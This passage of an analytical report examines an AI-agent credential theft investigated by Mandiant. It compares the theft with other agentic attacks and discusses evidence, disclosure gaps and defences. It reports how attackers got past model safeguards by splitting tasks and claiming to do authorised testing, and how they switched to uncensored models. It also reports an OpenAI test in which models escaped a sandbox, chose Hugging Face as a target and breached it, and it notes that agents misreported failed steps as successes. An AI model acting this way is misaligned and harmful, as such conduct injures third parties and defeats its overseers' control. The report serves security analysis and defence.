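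Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. The researchers removed skill from the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. This means the two share only about 8% of their variation (0.28 squared). The number of different techniques a user tried was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Whether people used Claude through a chat window, a direct programming connection or a coding agent also made little difference.

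The riskiest users stood out by using the model during live attacks. Most accounts used it for preparation, and 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Like this riskier minority, the attacker in the six-hour theft used AI during the live operation.

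This result follows partly from how the score is defined. One of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm, so a model that carries out an attack will score higher on it than one that only helps prepare it. The scores also measure how concerning an account was, not how much damage it did. But the share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

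### Behaviours without a catalogue entry

Security teams often describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques in which each technique has an ID. Companies can use these IDs to compare the attacks they have seen and to check whether their defences cover a given technique.

Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions and matched each one to an entry in the catalogue. But the catalogue covers individual actions, not who or what decided to take them. It had no IDs for three behaviours that marked the most dangerous users: an AI system coordinating the stages of an attack by itself, changing course in real time, and carrying out actions with no human intervention.

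The main example is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, whose operators used Claude "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator". The campaign received the maximum score of 100, but counting techniques would not have singled it out. It involved 30 techniques, while dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Anthropic has since begun discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover such behaviour.

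The same gap affects the six-hour theft. An analyst using the catalogue could record scanning, stolen credentials and traffic sent through another organisation's machines, but the list would look much the same if a criminal had done it all by hand over two weeks.

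## How was the operation found, and what has Google not said?

Mandiant investigated the break-in, but no outlet that covered Google's report says who first noticed it, when, or whether anyone interrupted the theft. Google has also left out several basic facts, so outsiders can't verify much of its account.

### What raised the alarm?

The published wording reveals little about how the operation was found. EconoTimes writes that Mandiant "observed" the campaign, and SiliconANGLE that Mandiant's investigators "traced" it to the attacker. Security companies use "observed" for anything they find evidence of, sometimes months later, so the word doesn't necessarily mean that Mandiant watched the theft live.

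The coverage credits Mandiant, and clients usually call Mandiant after they have found something wrong, so somebody had probably noticed a problem before the investigators arrived. The September report also draws on GTIG's tracking and Google's own platforms, and either could have turned up the theft instead.

The victim could have discovered the operation if its staff saw unfamiliar programs or a jump in outgoing traffic. One of the targets could also have discovered it. The agents sent their scans from the victim's addresses, which hid the attacker, but a target that looked up the source of a scan would have found the victim or its cloud provider and could have complained to either. Or the owner of a stolen key may have seen a stranger using it and traced the activity back. No public evidence favors any of these possibilities over the others.

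Organisations usually take far longer than six hours to notice an intruder. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days for some categories of intrusion. The comparison with the six-hour theft is loose, because Mandiant counts from the break-in and the six hours probably began later. But unless the attacker had already been inside for a long time, a victim that took the median time to notice would have done so long after the theft ended.

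### Did anybody stop the theft?

The operation was probably found after it had ended. According to eSecurity Planet, Google wrote that the attackers "completed" the campaign, which suggests that Mandiant reconstructed it afterwards. Somebody may still have shut the attackers out later, or cancelled some of the credentials before anyone used them.

Companies also tend to announce when they stop an attack. According to *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026), Google said in May that it had disrupted the criminals who planned to exploit a zero-day on a mass scale. Anthropic wrote in September that it had disrupted the activity in every case it described, and had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. No outlet reports a similar statement from Google about the six-hour theft. This is weak evidence that the theft was not stopped, because Anthropic was describing misuse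 of its own model and could close the accounts involved, while Mandiant may have had no such power over the chatbot in this case.

Techzine's *Google*, a short article on the September report, ends by saying that Google has disabled "the affected accounts" and that DeepMind is using what it learned to refine its classifiers, the programs that flag misuse of a model. This line follows a passage on other subjects, including the trade in stolen AI accounts, and describes Google's response to misuse in general, though a reader could easily assume that it includes the account behind the six-hour theft. Morris similarly lists "account disruption" among Google's general responses.

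The coverage connects disabled assets to only one particular operation, by the suspected China-linked group that tried to design an attack framework with Gemini. Google can disable accounts on its own services, but if the attacker in the six-hour theft used another company's chatbot, Google may have had no account to disable.

### How investigators reconstruct an agent's work

An AI agent needs written instructions and receives the result of each step as text, whereas an intruder who works by hand can keep the plan in their head. Many coding tools also save the whole conversation so that the user can return to it. Investigators who gain access to the machine where it is saved may therefore find the plan and the model's stated reasons for each step, as well as the commands.

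Instruction files are the easiest of these records to interpret. They show what the attacker wanted the agents to do, though not whether the agents did it. Their dates may also show whether the attacker prepared them in advance.

Prompt logs come closer to showing what happened. Coding tools often leave a log on the user's computer, even though the model may run in its maker's data centre. In the Talos study of August 2026, Biasini found three kinds of activity in logs from attackers' machines: writing malicious software, expanding criminal campaigns, and looking for software flaws. Those logs come from other cases, and Talos did not investigate the six-hour theft.

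The Talos logs also preserved the order of events, including refusals by models, which an investigator could not have learned from the finished malware alone. In one case, a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, but only after it had built the tools. In another, a model refused a request, and the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

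Agents may also write session notes. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in long jobs an agent often records what it has finished and what remains. A person who resumes the job the next day can use the same notes. Investigators can read them as a diary of the attack, but a model can record a failed step as successful. Investigators therefore have to check the notes against other records, such as when files changed and what connections the machine made.

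If no conversation survives, investigators can look for patterns in the commands. A failing script usually repeats the same command exactly. A person stops to read the error, perhaps for several minutes. An agent often tries a series of slightly different commands a few seconds apart. A programmer can also write a script that varies its attempts, but a person would find it hard to make hundreds of varied corrections within an hour.

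Such patterns matter more when the tools are ordinary. An investigator who finds a common scanner on a machine can't tell from its presence whether a person or an agent used it, but might be able to tell from how it was used. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described campaigns in which agents broke into several kinds of system with standard tools while "leaving distinct operational traces". Dekel and Fakterman work for Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, and published their findings in November. These campaigns were separate from the one that Mandiant investigated.

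Attackers' own servers can provide further records. In April, The DFIR Report (2026), a site that publishes investigations of intrusions, found an exposed server whose operator used the AI tools Claude Code and OpenClaw in daily work. Files on the server showed that the tools helped with troubleshooting, coordination and improvements to the system for collecting stolen data. The files also revealed the alerts the operator received through the messaging app Telegram.

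The security company CloudSEK recovered about 800 lines of logs from a gateway, a program that passes requests to a language model and returns its answers. The logs show the gateway relaying requests during at least one intrusion, which is better evidence that the model was used during the attack than the mere presence of an AI tool.

CloudSEK's case also shows how quickly such evidence can disappear. By 30 July 2026, outside scans no longer found two of the server's services. The operator may have removed them after the discovery, or the hosting company may have given the address to another customer. Evidence on rented cloud machines is especially easy to lose, since an intruder with enough permissions can delete a machine and its data within minutes.

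Investigators also see a biased sample, because they recover logs from attackers who left a server open or forgot to delete their files. Talos says that attackers make mistakes and chatbots leave traces. More careful criminals may use agents in ways that rarely appear in such studies.

### What Mandiant probably recovered

Google is not reported to have described Mandiant's evidence, but we can infer some of it from the account. ITPro calls the prompt "simple", so someone at Google or Mandiant had probably read it, most likely in a log or saved session. The description of the playbooks as preconfigured markdown files suggests that Mandiant found the actual files. To put the campaign at under six hours, investigators needed start and end times, which they could have taken from file dates, the victim's cloud records or the chatbot's log.

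The attacker deployed the framework in the victim's cloud, which would have helped the investigation because Mandiant could examine those machines with its client's permission. It would normally have no access to a criminal's laptop. But the chatbot may not have run in the cloud. The attacker could have run it on a laptop and let it control the cloud machines over the internet, in which case most of the conversation would have stayed with the attacker.

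The difference affects how far to trust the claim that the agents worked without manual intervention. A complete log would show each message the attacker typed, and might show whether the tool had permission to run commands without asking. With only the victim's records, Mandiant would have had to infer the lack of intervention from the speed and pattern of the commands. A person can approve a command with one keystroke, so a fast sequence doesn't prove that nobody was approving them.

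### The Recon server

The September report also described "Recon", the exposed server that GTIG found separately. It was a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to direct activity on other computers, and it ran an automated system for scouting targets and managing stolen credentials. Besides the instruction files and the "memory" folder, CyberInsider lists a folder whose name refers to OpenClaw, the AI agent program that The DFIR Report found in its own case.

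GTIG seems to have found the system just before its operator finished it. Shortly after the discovery, a working dashboard replaced the exposed list of files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The dashboard could organise, check and manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time, including API keys for cloud and AI services.

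The Recon server and the six-hour theft are separate cases, but they are easy to confuse because both involved agents, written instructions and credentials in bulk. CyberInsider and Morris both write that GTIG found the system "separately", and Infosecurity Magazine lists it as a different example. Techzine confuses the two when it names AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md as the playbooks in the six-hour theft. CyberInsider places both files on the Recon server and does not name the playbooks in Mandiant's case.

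No outlet reports that Google linked the server to the theft. The same operator could still be behind both, but the file names are poor evidence of that. Programmers commonly use the name AGENTS.md for a file of instructions to a coding agent, so two unrelated criminals could easily both have one.

The numbers don't fit well either, because "thousands", Google's count of the stolen credentials, would be an odd way to describe the more than 23,800 secrets on Recon. Treating the cases as one would imply a theft rate of about one credential every 0.9 seconds over six hours. No source supports that rate, and the secrets on Recon could have taken months to collect.

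GTIG found Recon on an exposed server, but Mandiant's case came from an investigation of a break-in, and what prompted that investigation is still unknown. Merging the two cases would also make it seem that Google discovered the theft through the exposed server.

Mitchell quoted GTIG on a move from infostealers to "offensive agentic harvesting" without saying which operation GTIG meant. Infosecurity Magazine uses the same phrase to describe Recon, so GTIG was very probably writing about the server.

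### What Google has not disclosed

EconoTimes lists four of the gaps below: the identities of the attacker and the victim, the exact number of stolen credentials, and what happened to them. None of the coverage gives the other missing details.

| Missing fact | What outsiders cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| The attacker | Whether one person or a large group ran the theft, how skilled they were, and whether they have done it before |
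| The victim | How well it protected its cloud systems, and whether it agrees with Google's account |
| The chatbot and its model | Whether safeguards failed, and whether the maker could have noticed the misuse |
| The way in | Whether AI helped with the break-in, and whether a common precaution would have prevented it |
| The exact number of credentials | How fast the agents stole them, and how the theft compares in size with others |
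| The owners of the credentials | Whether the agents broke into many systems or found most of the credentials in a few, and whether the owners know |
| What became of the credentials | How much harm the theft caused |

ITPro claims that the framework gave the attacker the speed and scale of a larger group. That would be much more impressive if the attacker was one person with little money than if it was already a large group. The Hacker News calls the attacker a "hacking group" and Techzine calls it a "hacker collective", while EconoTimes and SiliconANGLE use the word "actor". Security companies use "actor" for both individuals and groups, so The Hacker News and Techzine may simply have chosen a more familiar word.

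Outsiders would probably learn the most from the chatbot's name. If it was a commercial product, its maker may have a record of the session and could confirm how much the attacker typed and explain why the model helped. Talos found that attackers often got past a model's safeguards just by claiming to have permission. The attacker in this theft may have done the same, described the scanner as ordinary security work, or used a model without safeguards. A company would need to know which of these happened to decide how to prevent a repeat.

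These gaps matter most immediately to the people and organisations whose credentials the agents stole, because they are unlikely to cancel them unless they know about the theft. If Mandiant recovered a list of the stolen credentials, Google or the victim could have warned the owners privately, but no outlet reports whether either did.

Google has ordinary reasons for withholding some details. Mandiant's clients expect confidentiality, and a company might hesitate to hire investigators who could later name it in a report. Revealing how the attacker got in could expose other organisations with the same weakness. Google also shared limited information about the attackers and the target in the May zero-day case, as O'Brien noted. It may not know some of the details itself. The description of the attacker as "suspected" to be financially motivated suggests that Google was inferring the motive.

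These reasons don't explain every omission. Google could probably say how many faults the agents repaired, how long the planning took and whether the harvested credentials still worked without identifying its client. GTIG gave The Hacker News this kind of detail about two credential-stealing programs that TeamPCP used, including their programming languages, the months when the group used them and how their features differed. But TeamPCP had spread its malware widely and other researchers had already written about it, so Google had less to protect in that case.

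### How far can one source be trusted?

Mandiant investigated the theft, and nobody else who has written about it appears to have had direct access to the investigation. Its account is therefore much more reliable than an outsider's guess, but Mandiant also chose what to publish and sells protection against such attacks.

Google promotes its security products and services alongside its findings. The September report has a link offering a demonstration of Google's threat intelligence service just above the executive summary. The October report by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant has a link for contacting Mandiant's consultants in the same position. In November, Google's summary of its short post promoted Google AI Threat Defense, which uses Gemini, in the same sentence that mentioned the shift to autonomous attacks.

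Such commercial interest is normal in the industry. Dekel and Fakterman's article lists 15 related Palo Alto Networks products and services before its text begins. Most companies that can investigate these attacks also sell something to prevent them, so a reader who dismissed every source with a commercial interest would have very few left. It is more useful to ask which parts of an account a company could easily exaggerate.

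GTIG qualified its claims about how new and how autonomous the hacking was, which makes its account more credible, since a company that only wanted to frighten customers would have had little reason to do so. The victim, and possibly the chatbot's maker, also have records that could expose a false claim, although both may prefer to keep quiet.

The number of news reports adds almost nothing to the evidence, because The Hacker News, ITPro, SiliconANGLE and Infosecurity Magazine all quote the same remark by Google's Hultquist about criminals who ran a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. The outlets disagree on some details, such as whether agents made the first break-in, most likely because they paraphrased the report differently.

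Some articles quote people outside Google, but they don't discuss the evidence or claim to know anything about the theft itself. ITPro quotes Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck on how hard it is to protect AI models, agents and their suppliers. EconoTimes quotes Bryan Vuong, the head of a startup that sells an AI tool for checking code, on the gap between attackers' abilities and small businesses' resources.

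The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on the theft in its incident database. *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* attributes its account to Google, so it is not an independent second source. The entry also labels its text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members.

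Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells threat intelligence, provides some independent support for the wider trend. It found that attacks using AI became more visible in the first half of 2026 but "remained mostly additive" to established methods, which fits GTIG's view that the agents used familiar techniques. The finding doesn't confirm that this theft happened or how long it took.

Mandiant could have used dated files and network records to establish that a theft took place and roughly how long it lasted, and the victim could fairly easily have spotted an error in either finding. Google's claim that the agents worked without manual intervention is less certain, because someone who watched the entire session without typing anything would have left almost the same records as someone who was away.

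## How does it compare with other attacks run by AI agents?

Outsiders can't check the six-hour theft directly, but they can compare it with other attacks in which AI agents did much of the work, five of which have fairly detailed public accounts. The theft stands out for how quickly the attacker got from a plan to a result and how many credentials the agents took from third parties. Its techniques and the agents' degree of autonomy look fairly ordinary.

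### A spying campaign in 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days closing accounts and working out how far the campaign had spread.

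People chose the targets and built the framework that ran Claude. They got past its safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Claude then explored networks, tested weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at about four to six important decisions per campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

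Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies can look for in their own records. Without them, nobody could check the account against other evidence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models complied so readily with attackers when they often refuse or mislead everybody else. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a decision that takes a person one minute may matter more than an hour of scanning.

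Attacks that companies have reported since then make Anthropic's general claim, that agents can run most stages of an intrusion, much easier to believe than it was in 2025, but they don't confirm the details of this campaign.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. No one told the models to attack Hugging Face. They inferred that the site might hold solutions to their test, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

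The agents got out of the isolated test environment and reached the public internet on 8 July. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, shared them with agents in other test runs, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, obtained some of its internal credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked one other online service, which OpenAI doesn't name in its summary of the incident.

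OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to end the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Staff took it offline, fixed the problems they had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the break-in began within days.

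Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before either company had linked the intrusion to OpenAI's tests. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets.

This is the best documented of the attacks compared here. The attacker's side and the victim's side have both published accounts, and OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings. Fortune (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis, although OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The public must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June.

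### The attack on Taiwan's government

A week before the Hugging Face break-in, agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a report by the security software company Tenable, describes the operator as suspected of links to China. The operator combined two freely available agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, into a framework that could run up to eight agents at once in each wave.

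The agents started from a single government web portal and mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. They got into accounts by guessing passwords based on employees' identifiers and solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The operation then reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, suppliers of government technology and a government email system. Tenable doesn't say what, if anything, the agents took from these.

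Tenable calls the attack "near-autonomous", a term it takes from Kevin Surace, the head of the security company TokenCore. Surace pointed out that people had still chosen the targets, set the objectives, assembled the framework and reportedly persuaded the model it was running an authorised test.

It is less clear who decided to target the nuclear agency and the energy companies. Tenable says the agents chose when to expand into new sectors, but it also treats the order of the targets as a sign of Chinese intelligence priorities. If the agents picked the order themselves, that order is much weaker evidence about who was behind them.

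Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August without blaming a particular state. Most of the detail comes from Dream Security, which recovered a 160-megabyte archive from the operation. No other company has published a technical analysis of that archive, so the claims about what the agents decided for themselves depend on one source, as they do for the six-hour theft.

### Two operations that mostly failed

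On 7 May 2026, in the same quarter as the six-hour theft, an agent working for a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe spent a session looking for systems to break into but didn't get into any. The agent ran on DeepSeek, a language model from China, and knaithe controlled it through Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the session's records and found no instructions from knaithe after the initial task.

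The agent first tried to exploit a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations online and identified one that ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent noted that it was stuck, then compared ten families of products to find a better target. It chose n8n, a program that automates routine office work, partly because the public attack code for it was popular with programmers.

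More than 25,000 n8n installations in China were visible from the internet. The agent sampled about 100 of them, checked roughly 40 more closely and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack also needed a web form that anyone could open without logging in, and the agent had not found one by the end of the records.

knaithe did better by hand. In separate operations, using ordinary scripts and different flaws, the hacker copied data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. It would be easy to conclude that the person was more skilled than the agent, but they were attacking different software. An agent that had started with the flaws knaithe used might have got in too.

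Unit 42 says the agent did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That estimate seems high for a job that involved checking about 40 machines. A person might have needed a day or two to compare the products and read the attack code, and a short script could have checked the machines.

A Chinese-speaking crime group that Cisco Talos labels UAT-10147 worked on a far larger scale. The group attacks web servers to steal data and manipulate search results for profit. Talos says the group uses AI agents to coordinate its work after a break-in. CyberInsider reports that Talos discovered the activity in early 2026, when investigators saw a compromised machine contacting a download server. The group had left the server's files, including a list of roughly 170,000 web addresses to attack, open to anyone.

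Chen (2026), in *Countering AI with AI*, examined 6,360 files from an exposed server belonging to the group. The lists and scans in the files covered more than 650,000 systems, mostly in Asia and the Pacific, but Chen found much less evidence of successful break-ins. AI had very probably written 209 of the files, but for most of the others the evidence was mixed or inconclusive.

ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* gives the counts from Chen's study. The group ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers that used a particular hosting program, ran code on 18 Windows web servers, and got past the login on 19 servers that used another hosting program. That makes 61 systems, about one for every 11,000 on the group's lists, though it may not have attacked every system it listed. All three methods relied on old flaws that the software's makers had already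 fixed.

### The six cases side by side

| Case and date | Goal | What people did | What the agents did | Time taken | Confirmed harm | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour theft, April to June 2026 | Probably money | Broke into a cloud system, supplied a prompt and playbooks | Planned and built the tools, scanned, stole credentials, repaired faults | Under six hours, probably not counting the break-in | Theft of thousands of third-party credentials | Google, from Mandiant's investigation |
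| Claude Code campaign, detected September 2025 | Spying | Chose about 30 targets, built the framework, made four to six key decisions per campaign | Explored networks, tested weaknesses, collected credentials, sorted data | No total published | A small number of successful intrusions | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Solving a hacking test | Set the test, switched off safeguards, resumed testing after warnings | Left the test environment, chose the target, broke in | About five days | Access to internal data and credentials, copying of four private code collections | OpenAI and Hugging Face; METR and Redwood Research for 7 to 13 July |
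| Taiwan's government, 1 to 4 July 2026 | Probably spying | Chose at least the first target, built the framework, misled the model | Mapped 21 systems, guessed passwords, copied records | About four days | Takeover of 85 accounts, theft of more than 2,564 personnel records | Taiwan's digital ministry for the attack; Dream Security for most details, as told by Tenable |
| knaithe, agent session of 7 May 2026 | Breaking into whatever was vulnerable | Set the task; attacked other systems by hand | Chose flaws and targets, failed to get in | One session of unstated length | None by the agent; by hand, data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 systems | Unit 42 |
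| UAT-10147, discovered early 2026 | Data theft and search fraud | Ran the campaign; exact share unclear | Coordinated work after break-ins; AI also wrote or changed attack scripts | No total published | Access to about 60 systems | Cisco Talos |

### Speed and reach

The theft took under six hours, the shortest time of any successful operation whose length we know. The attack on Taiwan's government took about four days, and the one on Hugging Face took about five.

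The gap narrows if you compare stages instead of whole operations. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that work as one) in under 13 hours. OpenAI describes the extent of that access more cautiously in its own report, as control equivalent to an administrator's in one cluster and a privileged program in another.

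The six-hour theft also differed in its reach. The agents seem to have taken a little from many organisations that had nothing to do with the first victim, whereas those at Hugging Face and in Taiwan moved from one system to the next inside a single organisation or a connected group of them. An attacker with many unrelated targets can skip any that resist, which suits a machine because boredom and repeated failure don't discourage it.

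Attacking many targets also produces bigger numbers. If "thousands" means at least 1,000, the agents in the six-hour theft took at least 167 credentials an hour, while those in Taiwan broke into less than one account an hour. But the agents in Taiwan had to guess passwords, which is slower than copying keys from a badly protected server, so the difference in speed is little evidence of which system was better.

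UAT-10147 is the most useful comparison because it also scanned widely but gained very little. Its attack on one hosting program worked on about 0.18% of the servers it tried. At that rate, an attacker who needed 400 vulnerable systems (roughly the number that yielded 1,000 logins in the ten-day campaign Fadilpašić reported) would have to try about 217,000 servers running the right software. The six-hour attacker may have had a more reliable flaw to exploit, a better list of targets, or the luck to find a few servers that held many keys, and any of these could explain more of the result than the agents did.

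### Technique and autonomy

The techniques in these cases are mostly old. According to Tenable, the agents in Taiwan got in through weak passwords and through flaws that a standard security test would have found. Tenable calls this kind of attack "additive, not transformative", meaning that agents carry out familiar steps faster and in parallel. The six-hour theft also fits that description.

The Hugging Face case is less similar to the six-hour theft. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then found further weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Nobody has reported anything similar in the theft.

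Attackers also use the same tools, which makes their operations look alike. The operator in Taiwan and knaithe both used Hermes Agent, though Tenable knows of no link between them. Tenable thinks free tools like this one push their users towards the same methods and a similar level of ability.

The six-hour theft ranks somewhere in the middle for autonomy. The attacker seems to have intervened less than the operators of the 2025 spying campaign did, since Anthropic counted several human decisions per campaign and Google reported that the scanning and repairs ran without manual intervention. But the agents in the later attack also had an easier job. A thief who collects keys in bulk can write down most of the decisions beforehand, while spies have to decide which network to enter next and which documents matter, and a mistake may expose them.

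OpenAI's agents were clearly more autonomous than the agents in the six-hour theft, because they chose the victim themselves. exploit_agent, the system that Google reported in November, was also clearly more autonomous, and knaithe's agent arguably was too. After one instruction, knaithe's agent chose a flaw, gave up on it, chose another and picked its own targets, but it didn't break into anything. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since the agents in the six-hour theft stole thousands of credentials while following somebody's playbook.

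### Where the agents failed

Every case with a detailed record includes a lot of failure. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. In Taiwan the agents downloaded sample code for the government's login system and reviewed it for weaknesses, but this produced no working attack. UAT-10147 tried for ten days to crack an encryption key and failed. It also tried to guess remote-login passwords and exploit a dozen flaws in WordPress add-ons across many systems, with very few confirmed break-ins.

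In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents at Hugging Face had taken about 17,600 actions. Even there, most of the actions failed, by the company's account, but the few that worked were enough for the attack to succeed. Hugging Face said AI agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test" and allow failed paths to be replaced faster.

A high failure rate is less reassuring than it sounds. A person usually gives up after 50 failures in a row, but an agent can fail that many times in the first few minutes and keep trying, as long as the target doesn't lock it out. Tenable cites another 2026 case, an extortion campaign known as JADEPUFFER, in which an agent worked out why a step had failed and issued a correction within 31 seconds. The agents in the six-hour theft probably failed hundreds of times too.

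Preparation may explain why those agents succeeded when knaithe's got stuck. knaithe's agent had to decide what to attack and decided badly. It treated the popularity of some attack code as a sign that the attack worked widely, and only later checked what the attack required. The six-hour attacker's playbooks may have already specified what to attack. The model's capability may matter more, though. OpenAI's agents had no playbook for attacking Hugging Face, but the one that did most of the work was a highly capable research model that the company had not released.

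knaithe's agent failed to breach anything in May, but that result may already be out of date. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published in November, describes attackers who used Cairn to breach targets in these sectors autonomously. Cairn is one of the open-source frameworks that also appear in Google's November tracker. Two reports about different attackers don't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to treat the May session as the limit of what agents can do.

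### Why the cases are hard to rank

Each of these accounts comes from someone who could see only part of the attack. An AI company can read what the attacker typed and what the model answered, so Anthropic could count human decisions, but it can see less of what happened inside the victims' networks. A victim has a clearer view of its own network but sees less of the attacker's exchanges with the model. Unit 42 and Talos worked mainly from files on the attackers' servers, which are better evidence of plans and attempts than of damage. Mandiant may have had little beyond the victim's records.

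Even a victim with detailed logs can miss important facts about an attack. Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and correctly concluded that an autonomous system had carried out the attack. But it didn't know which model was involved, and it described the intrusion as the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. According to Willison, OpenAI's involvement came to light on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that it had already done so. If OpenAI had said nothing, the attack might have been remembered as the most advanced criminal operation of the year.

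The reports also measure different things. Google counts credentials, Tenable counts accounts and personnel records, and Talos counts servers. One administrator's key to a large company could be worth more than 5,000 expired tokens, so these totals don't show which attack was worse. The times aren't directly comparable either. Google's six hours cover planning, building and theft, while the four days in Taiwan cover 12 separate waves of attack, possibly with long pauses between them.

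Claims to be first don't help much either. Anthropic presented the 2025 campaign as the first reported case of AI-orchestrated spying. Tenable calls JADEPUFFER the first documented agentic threat actor. In July, Hugging Face described an intrusion that an AI system had driven "end to end", four months before Google claimed a first for exploit_agent. These claims can all be true if the companies define an attack, an attacker or autonomy slightly differently. Tenable's seven incidents include both crimes that people planned and an AI model's escape from a safety test.

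The biggest problem is probably that victims and investigators rarely report failed attacks, and many targets never notice them. The public knows about the failures of knaithe and UAT-10147 because both left their files open on the internet. In knaithe's case, the agent exposed the files by sharing the wrong folder.

We therefore can't tell from Google's account how likely such an attack is to work. Perhaps most criminals with a foothold in a network, a chatbot and a few pages of instructions could now steal thousands of credentials in an afternoon. Or perhaps dozens tried in the spring of 2026 and Mandiant happened to investigate the one that worked. UAT-10147's results make the second possibility more plausible than it would seem from the headlines about the theft, but a single group is weak evidence.

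## What could have stopped it or limited the damage?

The attacker needed a compromised cloud account, unblocked internet access from that account, credentials the agents could reach at other organisations, and a chatbot that did not refuse the work. Without any one of these, the theft would have failed or been smaller. But Google has not said how the attacker got into the cloud account or how the agents got into the systems they stole from, so nobody outside the investigation can say which measure would have worked. The evidence for each measure comes from other attacks.

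### Why six hours is too fast

When software raises an alert, an analyst has to decide whether it is real, someone with authority has to approve disconnecting the machine, and an engineer has to do it. Each step might take an hour on a weekday and much longer on a Sunday night. John Hultquist was warning about attackers who finish before those people do when he told The Hacker News that agents would create "a scaled, faster adversary" and that criminals would prefer attacks "faster than we can respond to".

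Stealing credentials suits this approach because the theft is complete as soon as the credentials are copied, and removing the thief from the network afterwards doesn't undo it. The thief also has less need to hide. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes the same problem with ARTEX, a freely available attack framework. Its traffic is noisy enough to set off alerts, but some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

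The theft took under six hours, but companies usually take days to notice an intruder. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for 2025, though that period probably starts at a different point from the six hours. The median was nine days when an organisation found the intruder itself, and 25 days when an outsider such as the police or a security company had to tell it. Many owners of the stolen credentials may have depended on such a warning, since a brief scan from a reputable address is easy to overlook.

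Some companies discover intrusions much faster than the median. Organisations discovered 41.5% of the intrusions within a week, but Mandiant doesn't break that figure down, so we can't tell how many were discovered within six hours. The real share of quick discoveries is probably higher, because a company that removes an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant.

Attackers were also speeding up without AI agents. One criminal group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which does the serious damage. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant advises treating minor alerts as urgent. That makes sense for attacks by AI agents too, since an unfamiliar program on a cloud machine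 may be the only warning before a theft. But it takes a lot of work, because somebody has to check every minor alert and most turn out to be harmless.

### Securing the first cloud account

A company can make its cloud accounts harder to break into by requiring a second proof of identity that resists phishing. A physical security key, for example, checks which website is requesting the login and won't work on a fake one. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends such methods in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).

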